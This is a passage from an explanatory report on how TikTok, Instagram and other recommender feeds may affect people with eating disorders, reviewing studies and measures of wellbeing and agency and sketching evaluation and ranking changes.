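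*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) surveyed 230 undergraduates, 78% of them women, about their symptoms, their TikTok activity and how often they compared themselves with people who looked better. The researchers tested whether engaging with videos about appearance and eating leads TikTok to recommend more of them, and whether those recommendations lead students to compare themselves with the people on screen, which then worsens their symptoms.

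To test such a chain, researchers estimate how strongly each step is associated with the next and multiply the estimates. In an invented example, suppose one more unit of engagement went with 0.5 more units of recommended content, one more unit of that content with 0.4 more units of comparison, and one more unit of comparison with 0.3 more units of symptoms. The indirect link would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dondzilo and colleagues found support for an indirect link of this kind in their survey, but no association between symptoms and either screen time or a general tendency to engage actively with videos.

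The arithmetic doesn't establish which link comes first, though. A student whose symptoms are already severe may compare herself more, pause on more of these videos and remember more of them when she fills in a questionnaire, which would produce much the same survey results. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues take the result to suggest that engagement adds to the effect on users and doesn't merely reflect concerns they already had, but answers from a single survey can't support that conclusion. Dondzilo and colleagues themselves describe their evidence as preliminary.

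### Six invented boys

Test accounts avoid one of these problems, because the investigators decide what the user does. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Harm used them for *The Looks Trap*, its report on TikTok and teenage boys. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes six accounts that the group opened in the US, the UK and Ireland, each for an invented 13-year-old boy. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, to imitate a boy anxious about his body. The investigators recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

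Harmful content about "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men go to great lengths to look more attractive, appeared within eight minutes. One account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes, and five of the six accounts had received some by the end. In the second hour, seven in ten recommendations were about body image or looksmaxxing, and the group judged that one in four broke TikTok's rules.

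Suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold from the first hour to the second. Harmful looksmaxxing content tripled over the same period, according to Antipov (2026), in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*. But *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, says the 19-fold rise came after its researchers had "simulated worsening body anxiety". The rise therefore shows how the system responded to stronger signals, not that the feed would have escalated if the accounts had carried on as before.

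The group also reported a rule-breaking post every 29 seconds, but this figure depends on how fast the accounts scrolled. If all six accounts ran for two hours, each saw a new post roughly every six seconds. The average TikTok video lasts about 30 seconds, so if one in four posts broke the rules, someone who watched every video to the end would see a rule-breaking one about every two minutes. The share of posts that break the rules is therefore a better measure of the feed, and it is high for an account registered to a 13-year-old.

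TikTok objected that the experiment didn't reflect how teenagers typically use the app and that six accounts couldn't represent all of them. It also pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. The objection about typical use has merit. A new account that pauses only on videos about appearance gives the system no other information, while a real boy also watches football and jokes and usually has months of viewing history. He might also get bored or upset and close the app. All six accounts imitated the same anxiety, so the investigators couldn't compare them with an account that paused only on football, for example.

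But even without typical users, *The Looks Trap* found that TikTok's safeguards can fail. A 13-year-old who is anxious about his looks may well pause on the same videos as the test accounts, and TikTok recommended those accounts material that the investigators thought broke its own rules. Six accounts are too few to establish how often this happens. Even among accounts that behaved in exactly this way, five out of six is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The earlier Australian test, in which single accounts received very different amounts of pro-eating-disorder content on three platforms, has the same weakness.

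Only companies can routinely change the system while leaving the users as they are. They do this by withholding a change from some users, called a holdout group, to measure its effect. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, about one such group. TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement. The group included a teenager who died, although this doesn't establish that the missing change contributed to the death. If a company chose such a group at random and also tracked users' wellbeing, it could learn how much the system itself contributes to harm. But it would leave some users without a protection it has reason to think they need.

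### What can a few minutes of videos do?

The clearest evidence for the third claim, that the content makes people worse, comes from experiments. In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28, most of them in Australia, to watch one of two seven-to-eight-minute compilations of TikTok videos. One was mostly pro-eating-disorder content, with about a minute of fitness and diet videos. The other showed nature, cooking, animals and comedy.

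Before and after watching, the women rated how they felt about their bodies on a nine-point scale, where higher is better. They also answered 22 questions about how much they had adopted society's ideals of appearance and how much pressure they felt to meet them. Total scores range from 22 to 110, where higher is worse.

| Measure | Videos | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | Pro-eating-disorder | 4.10 | 3.66 | −0.44 |
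| Body image | Neutral | 4.39 | 4.22 | −0.17 |
| Appearance ideals | Pro-eating-disorder | 68.91 | 70.79 | +1.88 |
| Appearance ideals | Neutral | 67.18 | 66.80 | −0.38 |

The women who watched nature and comedy also felt worse about their bodies afterwards. Blackburn and Hogg suggest that answering the same questions twice may have made women more critical of their appearance, or that two minutes of footage showing arms, legs and hands may have prompted comparisons. Either way, the effect of the harmful videos is the difference between the two groups' changes, 0.27 points, rather than the full 0.44-point change among the women who watched them. For appearance ideals, the difference is 2.26 points.

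Both effects are small, each about 0.16 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. Blackburn and Hogg report them as a partial eta squared of about 0.03, which here means that the choice of video accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in how much women's scores changed. For body image, if the changes roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman who saw the harmful videos would have a worse change than a randomly chosen woman from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the videos made no difference.

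A small effect can still be important, since this was a single exposure and most participants spent at least an hour a day on TikTok. About 64% of participants said they had already seen disordered eating content in their own feeds. An average can also hide large reactions in a few people, who may matter most here.

The experiment can't identify them, partly because of who took part. Of the 838 people who agreed to take part, 555 didn't give complete enough answers to include. Most of those who dropped out did so during questionnaires about their bodies and eating, which came before the videos, so the dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison between the two groups by much. But women who found such questions distressing were more likely to be missing. The researchers also excluded a participant who disclosed a past eating disorder diagnosis. The results therefore apply mainly to young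 women in general. Someone like Nora could react more strongly, or could have seen so much of this material that ten more minutes would make little difference.

There is a little evidence on people who are ill. Blackburn and Hogg cite a study by Green in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-eating-disorder content on Tumblr. Results for milder content are less consistent. In an experiment by Pryde and Prichard, also cited by Blackburn and Hogg, young women watched TikTok fitness videos that left out the harmful themes often found in such content. The videos worsened their mood and made them compare their appearance with others' more, but didn't make them less satisfied with their bodies.

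### Does the harm last?

Blackburn and Hogg measured body image straight after the video, and the effect may have gone by the next morning. Whether that matters depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose that one viewing a day lowers body image by 0.27 points and that a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains a day later. After many days, the total effect approaches:

0.27 + 0.27r + 0.27r² + … = 0.27 / (1 − r)

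The total effect never exceeds 0.3 points if only a tenth of it remains from one day to the next, but approaches 2.7 if nine-tenths remains, which is a very large change on a nine-point scale. People may also get used to the videos or become more sensitive to them, which would change the daily effect from 0.27 points. A single session isn't enough to tell which of these possibilities is closest to the truth.

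Studies that follow people for longer have so far been inconclusive. According to Griffiths and colleagues' review, Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on later body image, or of body image on later TikTok use. They tested whether a girl who used TikTok more than usual for her later had worse body image than usual for her. This is a good method because girls who use TikTok a lot may have poor body image for unrelated reasons. But the study had far too few participants to detect such changes reliably. It also measured total TikTok use, which can rise without any increase in the harmful content a girl sees.

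Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with TikTok videos about restrictive eating, and both disordered eating and engagement increased over time. This suggests that disordered eating leads people to the content, in addition to any effect the content has on them. However, according to the review, the analysis didn't separate differences between students from changes within each student, so it can't show that a student's own symptoms rose after she watched more.

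Time spent on TikTok seems to be a poor guide to harm. Dondzilo and colleagues found no link between screen time and symptoms, and the 2024 comparison found similar use by people with and without eating disorders. In Blackburn and Hogg's study, average scores on a test of disordered eating rose from 14.8 among participants who used TikTok for up to an hour a day to 19.1 among those who used it for more than three, but chance could easily explain the differences. Only 34 women were in the heaviest-use group, so the study doesn't rule out a modest link.

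What people do while watching may matter more. In the 2024 study, people with eating disorders compared their appearance with others' on TikTok more often than healthy people did. The difference was 0.86 standard deviations, so the average participant with an eating disorder did this more often than about 80% of the healthy group, again assuming a bell curve. Participants with eating disorders also found it harder to stop using the app. Two people could therefore watch the same videos for the same length of time and feel quite different afterwards.

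### Do some people feel better?

Pruccoli and colleagues surveyed 78 children and adolescents with eating disorders, and 59% said that TikTok had lowered their self-esteem. Those who said so were more likely to have searched for both dieting content and recovery content. What they found may have harmed them, or they may have searched for help because they already felt worse.

In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported an internal slide about Meta's own surveys that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In the company's public reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) explained that the figure referred only to girls who said they were struggling with their body image. Of those girls, about a third said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better and 45.5% said it made no difference.

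For 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness, sadness and eating issues, more of the girls who reported the problem said that Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among lonely girls, for example, 51% said it made things better and 13% said it made them worse. Body image was the exception for girls, while boys reported more help than harm on all 12 problems.

Meta published these figures to defend itself, but they are worth taking seriously, and they fit what adults with eating disorders said in interviews about finding support online. Neither the figures nor the slide can establish whether Instagram helped or harmed users, because the research, as Raychoudhury acknowledged, didn't measure cause. A lonely girl who messages her friends on Instagram can't easily know how she would have felt without it, and someone who reports "eating issues" may not have an eating disorder. It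 also makes little sense to offset one girl's decline with another's improvement, as readers might when comparing percentages, because a company could try to preserve the improvement and prevent the decline.

*Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image. It found potentially positive effects from body-positive videos, which encourage people to love their bodies, and from body-neutral videos, which treat appearance as less important. Most of the studies used unrepresentative samples of young women, and it isn't clear whether the effects are specific to TikTok or apply to short videos in general.

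A feed may not deliver the videos that researchers would choose, either. In one analysis that Kruger and colleagues summarise, 67.8% of 342 TikTok videos tagged as body-positive contained no body-positive theme. They also mention an adolescent girl whose feed was full of videos that claimed to oppose pro-eating-disorder content. She said the videos had inspired her to restrict her eating.

### What would better evidence look like?

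Griffiths and colleagues call for larger studies that follow people over time, and for experiments with more realistic feeds. Researchers could ask several hundred people in treatment to donate their TikTok records and fill in a symptom questionnaire every month. They could then check whether Nora, for example, tends to have worse symptoms than usual the month after she sees more diet videos than usual. A relapse that had already begun could still cause both the extra videos and the worse symptoms, so researchers would also need to assign some people at random to a feed with less diet content. Trials of leaving social media also assign people at random, but they remove recovery videos along with diet videos.

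| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | What a platform delivered to real people, and whether people with a diagnosis received more of it | Why they received it, or whether it harmed them; volunteers may also be unusual |
| Company records | What very large numbers of people saw and did, and what changing the system does if the company uses a random holdout group | How people felt, unless the company asks them; outsiders usually see only what a company publishes or someone leaks |
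| Test accounts | What the system can recommend in response to known behaviour, including content its safeguards should have stopped | How often real users have the same experience, or how it affects them |
| Laboratory exposure | Whether a particular set of videos causes an immediate change in mood or body image | Whether the effect lasts, whether it builds up, or how people react to a feed that adapts to them |

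## How can wellbeing and agency be measured?

Researchers using any of these methods still have to decide what counts as Nora doing better or worse. The quickest measures come from records that platforms already keep on every user. The slowest take months and cover only people willing to fill in questionnaires, but they come closest to what most people mean by wellbeing.

### From viewing records to questionnaires

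A platform's records show whether Nora opened the app today, how long she stayed and whether she was still watching at two in the morning. Late-night viewing is probably the most useful of these for judging her wellbeing, since losing sleep is bad for her whatever she watched. Platform staff at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* thought that effortful actions, such as saving a post or writing a long comment, predicted continued use of a service better than quick ones. But Nora could keep using a service that makes her ill. Behavioural signals are also easy to manipulate. Moehring and colleagues describe creators who urge followers to like a post and shops that run contests people enter by sharing a post.

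Platforms can ask users directly for their opinion of a single post, with a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platform picks users and posts at random, so the answers don't come mainly from the few people who do most of the liking and reporting. Wording matters a good deal, though. Several workshop participants had found that people answer differently when asked about their own anger at a post than when asked about other people's. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4, which may be why YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three milder kinds of praise in between. A company can also try out wordings until an innocuous question supports a change it already wanted to make.

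Most people never see these questions, so platforms rely on predicted answers. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

Questions about regret cover a whole session. A researcher might ask Nora, "How much of the time you just spent do you wish you had spent differently?" *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines regret as the value of the best option a person had, minus the value of what they did. If an evening of videos was worth 4 to Nora and calling a friend would have been worth 6, her regret is 2. Nobody can observe the evening she didn't have, so a survey records her guess about it. Someone who feels guilty about using her phone may report regret over time she enjoyed. The timing of the question can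 also make regret look lower than it is. Some services ask about the last session at the start of the next one, so people who regretted it enough to quit never see the question.

Moehring and colleagues suggest that outsiders run regret surveys to check platforms' own claims. They cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. According to Deseret News (2026), most of a sample of US college students in the *World Happiness Report* similarly wished that social media platforms didn't exist. These surveys are more informative about whether people want the services in their lives than about their feeds, because someone can wish Instagram had never existed and still be content with what it shows her.

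Mood prompts avoid relying on memory. Several times a day, Nora would rate on her phone how she feels right then, from 0 to 10. Researchers can then compare her ratings at different times. If she averages 6 overall but 5 just after using the app, the app may have lowered her mood, or she may open it when she already feels low. To help tell which, researchers also need ratings from before she opens it. People tend to ignore prompts when they are busy or upset, so some of the worst moments go unrecorded. A company could make its results look better by sending prompts mostly at times of day when people are usually cheerful.

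Surveys of bad experiences ask about particular events. Slides by Instagram (2024), which became public in a lawsuit, describe a survey from the summer of 2021 with 22 such questions. One asked whether people had ever "felt worse about yourself because of other peoples' posts", and another whether they had "felt a lack of control over what you see". Each respondent got five of the questions at random, and 51.6% said at least one of the five had happened to them in the past week. The share who had experienced any of the 22 was almost certainly higher.

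A survey like this can detect harm from borderline content, because Nora can report feeling worse about herself after a video that broke no rule. But it depends on her remembering the week accurately, and the averages can understate the heaviest exposure. Instagram's researchers counted "10 or more times" as 10, so someone who felt worse about herself fifty times in a week would add no more to the average than someone who felt that way ten times.

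Companies also choose which results to publish. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a 2025 deposition that the company generally doesn't share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). Such surveys do have problems, but the slides show that Instagram used this one to track its own progress.

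The slowest measures are validated scales, which are questionnaires that researchers have tested for consistency and compared with other evidence. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 7. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to judge language models by their effect on wellbeing, recommends this scale and the PERMA Profiler, which also covers relationships and meaning. It also suggests following people up days or weeks later. For symptoms of eating disorders, researchers often use the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire. People report, for example, on how many of the past 28 days thoughts about food made it hard to concentrate.

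Nora might understate her symptoms on a bad day, either because she doesn't see them as symptoms or because she fears more treatment. Scales of general wellbeing are also insensitive to feeds, and the workshop's participants reported that changes to ranking typically shift scores by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company that wanted to find no harm could choose a scale so broad that it would be unlikely to detect the effects of any change to its feed.

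### Counting agency

Researchers can ask people how much control they feel they have. *SwitchTube* (2026) repeatedly asked people this while they used different versions of a YouTube app, and they reported less control in the version where they couldn't turn recommendations off. But people can be wrong about how much control they have, and their answers also depend on the question. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) asked people only about control over their time, which discouraged them from considering other things, such as privacy.

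Evaluators can calculate four measures from the feed itself. Suppose Nora has written down what she does and doesn't want to see, and then asks the app for less diet content. Diet videos make up 15% of a sample of 200 items in the week before her request and 6% in the week after.

| Measure | Calculation | Nora's invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Match with stated wishes | Items that fit her list ÷ all items | 70 ÷ 200 = 35% |
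| Fall in unwanted content | 1 − (share after ÷ share before) | 1 − (6% ÷ 15%) = 60% |
| How long the fall lasts | Time until half of it has gone | 5 weeks, when diet videos pass 10.5% |
| Effort | Actions taken ÷ unwanted items avoided | 45 presses ÷ 90 videos = 0.5 |

The last row assumes that Nora sees 1,000 videos a week. Diet videos fall from 150 to 60, so she avoids 90 of them, but she has to press "not interested" 45 times. A single setting that had the same effect would take one press. The number of presses matters for Nora because each one requires her to look at another diet video.

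Some of the fall might have happened without her request. If diet videos also fell from 15% to 12% among similar users who made no request, perhaps because the new-year dieting season had ended, her 6% should be compared with 12%, which would mean her request halved the share of diet videos. The 6% is also uncertain because it comes from a small sample, with 12 diet videos out of 200. The true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%, and the range is wider if similar videos tend to be shown together.

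The results depend on what counts as a diet video. A company could cut the number of diet videos by replacing them with gym videos that upset Nora just as much. To prevent this, she could sort a sample of videos herself, and an auditor could check the software's labels against hers without knowing which videos came before her request. Measuring how well the feed matches her wishes also guards against a feed that removes everything she dislikes but fills the space with videos she doesn't care about.

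All four measures take her stated wishes as given, so researchers still need to ask where those wishes came from and whether they are stable.

### What an average hides

Suppose a change to a feed harms 3% of users by 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than the effect of many therapies in the opposite direction, and makes no difference to anyone else. The average effect is 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009 standard deviations. To find out whether an experiment could detect it, researchers use a standard formula for comparing two equal groups:

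n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people needed in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 is set by a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 by an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called "power".

Detecting an average effect of d = 0.009 takes about 194,000 people in each group. If researchers can directly study the people who are harmed, d is 0.3 and each group needs about 174. The average effect is 33 times smaller, and because the required sample size is proportional to 1/d², detecting it takes over 1,100 times as many people.

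The affected people may be hard to find. If they make up 3% of users, recruiting 348 of them from a random sample means screening about 11,600 people, even if everyone eligible agrees to take part. Screening questionnaires also misclassify some people. If only half of the people selected are affected, d falls to 0.15 and each group needs about 700 people. Recruiting them is still far easier than recruiting hundreds of thousands.

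A larger sample doesn't help when harms and benefits cancel out. If the same change also helped 9% of users by 0.1 standard deviations, the average effect would be zero, even in an experiment that included every user.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* mentions a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general wellbeing after a major change to ranking. If half of them had the new ranking and half the old, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. The result is good evidence against a large average effect, but the change could still have substantially harmed a small group.

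For this reason, Moehring and colleagues want platforms to report their measures of long-term value separately for different kinds of users, including the top 1% by various kinds of use. They also propose that platforms measure and publish how much recommender systems harm at-risk populations. Said and colleagues make a similar case to researchers, who often report a single score for all users.

However, testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a change has no effect and researchers test 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. They should name the groups that matter most before they see the data. People with eating disorders would be an obvious choice for a study of diet videos.

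### Why do short tests mislead?

Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before launching it. To measure longer-term effects, they keep a holdout group on the old version, often for six to twelve months. If they choose this group at random, it should differ from other users only in the version it gets, apart from chance differences, so the comparison stays fair even as the seasons, the news and the rest of the app change.

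A change to a recommender system can have opposite effects in the short and long term. Facebook removed several measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group, which didn't receive the change.

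People may take months to get tired of a worse feed. Suppose a change makes everyone who stays watch 2% more, but raises the share who quit each month from 1% to 1.5%. A two-week test shows a gain of nearly 2%. The gain disappears after about four months, and by the end of a year total viewing is 4% lower than it would have been:

1.02 × (0.985 ÷ 0.99)¹² ≈ 0.96

Wellbeing may change more slowly than viewing, especially if the effects of videos accumulate from one evening to the next. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose that platforms run holdout experiments continuously for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent third party audit them.

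Companies sometimes survey their holdout groups too. Instagram gave its 2021 survey of bad experiences both to ordinary users and to a holdout group that hadn't received some of that half-year's changes. People with the changes were less likely to report disturbing images, but more likely to report worries about how Instagram used their data. The company chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, but a sample that size could still miss harm to a small group. If people with eating disorders were 3% of users and a change made a further 30% of them feel worse about themselves, the overall figure would rise by only 0.9 points.

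In-app surveys miss people who have left the app, so researchers need another way to reach them. Comparisons with a holdout group, which keeps the old ranking system, can also miss effects that spread beyond the users who get the new one. If the new system rewards diet videos, creators may make more of them, and some will reach the holdout group too. The difference between the groups would then understate the harm.

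### What happens when people leave altogether?

The best-known experiments on social media and wellbeing ask people to stop using it. The largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 for staying off only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

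Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". On an index combining the three, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

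Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th, and leaving Instagram would move them to the 51.6th. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a large review that Allcott and colleagues cite improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse that group separately, so the finding needs repeating, but it fits the concern that averages hide larger effects on some groups.

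The experiment compares having a whole service with not having it. Someone who leaves Instagram loses the personalised feed, but also friends' photos, advertisements, notifications and the chance to post. If Nora left and felt better, she couldn't tell which of these had been the problem.

People who left Facebook or Instagram still used other personalised feeds. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, while those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. The Instagram result therefore comes closer to comparing Instagram with its rivals than to measuring life without feeds. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers would have to keep people on the same service, with the same friends and videos available, and randomly vary only how the software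 chose what to show them.

Other limits make the figures hard to apply to Nora. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, everyone in it was willing to leave for $25 a week, and it took place during an unusually tense period in American politics. The survey had no questions about eating or body image. Each person left while their friends stayed, which may feel quite different from everyone leaving together.

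The study by Allcott and colleagues is a strong reason to assign people at random. When they applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, comparing heavy users with light ones or following the same people over time, the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Smaller experiments have problems too. The seven earlier ones they reviewed had between 130 and 1,955 participants, and their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, with the highest coming from a study of 140 people.

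New experiments may fill some of these gaps. Most earlier participants came from the US and Western Europe, so Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan a field experiment across many countries. It follows pilots with 894 people in three countries. Noy and Rao (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Mental Health and Well-being Effects*, propose a study closer to what Nora needs. They want to pilot feed changes that reduce engagement with enviable content, and to measure the effect on welfare while people keep using the service.

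### Testing a recommender on old records

Experiments on real people are slow and can expose them to harm, so most researchers test recommender systems offline, using records of what people did in the past. Typically, they hide some of each person's viewing history, let the system make recommendations from the rest, and count how many of the hidden items it recommends. This rewards a system for predicting what people watched. If someone's hidden items include diet videos, a system that recommends them scores higher, whether or not the videos were good for that person.

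Analysts can partly correct for differences between what the old and new systems show. Suppose the old system showed Nora a certain kind of recovery video one time in ten, and the new one would show it five times in ten. They can give each recorded showing five times the weight to estimate how she would respond to the new system. But if the old system never showed her such a video, they have no response to reweight. Said and colleagues regard this as the central problem, since a better recommender is often meant to find good things the old one missed. They also cite a review in which 32% of papers on evaluating recommender systems used a single measure of success and over 70% used three or fewer.

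Researchers can learn more from records of people's past choices by adding information about the content. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) adds content warnings written by other members of the public to such records. One dataset combines 22.9 million film ratings with 137 warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people vote on whether a film contains things viewers may want to avoid. The other covers 306,111 stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with 45.9 million likes and 36 kinds of warning.

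With these, a researcher can check whether a recommender gives someone more of a sensitive topic than they chose before:

Amplification = (share of recommendations with the warning ÷ share of the person's history with the warning) − 1

Kovacs and colleagues measured how much recommenders amplified content warnings for 1,000 random users of each dataset. If 10% of the films someone liked had a warning for blood and 12 of their 100 recommendations do, amplification is 20%. Personalised recommenders amplified warnings less than simply recommending popular works or picking works at random did. The personalised recommenders also tended to recommend works with warnings less often than people had chosen them.

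That is a useful counterexample to the idea that personalisation always pushes people towards sensitive material. We can't infer much about TikTok from it, because the test used a single batch of recommendations and so couldn't show a rabbit hole developing. Nobody had voted on nearly four-fifths of the possible pairs of a film and a warning, so a system that favours obscure films could look safer than it is. The fan-fiction data are of little use for studying eating disorders, because only 67 of the stories carry a warning for body-shaming.

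The formula would compare Nora's feed with her viewing history, which is a poor standard for what she should see next because earlier recommendations partly shaped it. If 30% of what she has watched is diet content, a feed that keeps showing her 30% diet content has an amplification of zero. Comparing the feed with her written list of wishes would avoid this problem, but the two datasets contain no such lists.

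### An evaluation plan for Nora

If a platform developed a feed that keeps out diet videos when people recovering from eating disorders ask it to, one user's results couldn't show whether it works, because a person can have a good month for many reasons. Researchers would need to run a trial with a group of people in recovery.

1. **Set the goals.** On a good day, away from the app, Nora writes down what she wants more and less of. She sorts 100 videos from her feed, or asks someone she trusts to do it if looking at them would upset her, so that the researchers can check the software's labels.
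2. **Form the groups.** The researchers recruit about 220 people for each of two groups. That leaves at least 174 in each if a fifth drop out, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. They choose at random who gets the new feed now and who gets it in a year. Everyone keeps their usual treatment and the existing controls.
3. **Count what the feed shows.** Participants donate their records for two weeks before the trial and again after 1, 4, 12, 26 and 52 weeks. Each time, the researchers draw 200 random items per person and calculate the four measures of agency. They count recovery videos as well, in case the new feed removes those too.
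4. **Ask about daily life.** In the same weeks, participants answer two mood prompts a day and one question about regret. Nora can skip any question.
5. **Track health.** Every month, participants complete the symptom questionnaire and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and report how they are sleeping and whether they can eat with other people. Before the trial starts, the researchers name symptoms at six months as the main outcome.
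6. **Agree when to step in.** Clinicians decide in advance how large a decline would lead them to contact a participant, and who can end the trial early.

If symptoms improve more in the group with the new feed, Nora has good evidence that it helps people like her. If diet videos become rarer in her feed but her symptoms stay the same, she may be watching them on another app, so the researchers should ask about that before deciding that the videos don't matter. If her symptoms improve but she says the feed no longer shows her what she asked for, the researchers have found a gain in health and a loss of agency, and they should report both rather than combine them into a single score.

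## Does changing the ranking help?

A trial like this needs a new feed to test. Some new feeds take instructions from the user, but a platform can also change the order without asking anything of Nora. Under the original score, which counted only finishing and liking, her diet video beat the recovery video by 0.84 to 0.70. Any one of the following changes would reverse that order. (All the numbers are invented.)

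| Change | Diet video | Recovery video |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 × the chance that she presses "see less" (0.03 and 0) | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Add the chance that she would call the video worth her time (0.3 and 0.6) | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Drop viewing time and count only likes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Subtract 0.1 for each similar video among the last ten, which included two diet videos and no recovery videos | 0.64 | 0.70 |
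| Cut the score of borderline content by 30% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The platform could also leave the scores unchanged and reserve some places in the feed for helpful content, such as one place in ten for recovery videos that clinicians have checked.

Changing a ranking is easy, because a large enough weight can reverse almost any order. Knowing whether the change helps is harder. Dropping viewing time might well help people like Nora. In the 2024 data-donation study, people with and without eating disorders differed much less in what they liked than in what they received, so a feed based on likes might show the two groups more similar content. But viewing time was once added to fix a problem with ranking by clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and viewing time.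 Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back. A misleading title can win a click without holding anyone's attention, so ranking without viewing time might bring such titles back.

A platform can limit repetition without knowing anything about Nora's health. In the earlier example, where each diet video in an evening did her 0.1 units more harm than the one before, cutting ten videos to two would lower the harm from 5.5 units to 0.3. But the software would have to recognise the videos as similar. If it put food diaries, gym routines and before-and-after pictures in three categories and allowed two of each, she could still see six, which would do 2.1 units of harm. And if it treated everything about eating disorders as one topic, it would limit her recovery videos too.

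In 2018, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Ranking this borderline content lower addresses the problem, but it also relies on software recognising the content, and Meta's screening tools missed nearly all of the sensitive content in the company's study of teenagers. Recovery posts often contain mixed messages, so software could easily mistake one for borderline content. If it cut the recovery video's score to 0.49 and missed the diet video, Nora's feed would be worse than before.

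### If Nora never presses the button

The "see less" penalty can work even if Nora never presses the button, because the software can estimate her chance of pressing it from what similar users did. But each diet video she is shown without pressing it lowers that estimate, even if she hated the video. Suppose the system starts with the equivalent of 100 showings in which similar users pressed "see less" three times, then adds Nora's record. After n diet videos without a press, it estimates her chance at 3 ÷ (100 + n). The recovery video stays ahead of the diet video as long as the estimate is above 0.014. After 115 diet videos, the estimate falls just below that and the diet video comes first again.

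Most people are like Nora in this respect. Platform staff at the workshop behind *What We Know* said that at most a few percent of users use any control other than following. If someone never uses the button, a designer could treat that as missing information instead of approval, which would keep Nora's estimate at 0.03.

Negative feedback can improve a feed for everyone even if people rarely give it. A Facebook analysis in 2022 found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company ranked posts partly by predicted dislike, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. But the people who give negative feedback may not be those who most need protection. One of Parnell's interviewees described how the "not interested" button tempted them to look at the creator's account. Someone who avoids the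 button for that reason gives the system no feedback to learn from.

### Ranking by predicted answers

According to the workshop's 2024 report, there was no clear public evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers makes people return more often, although several platforms had seen signs of it. Companies have since published some evidence that it does.

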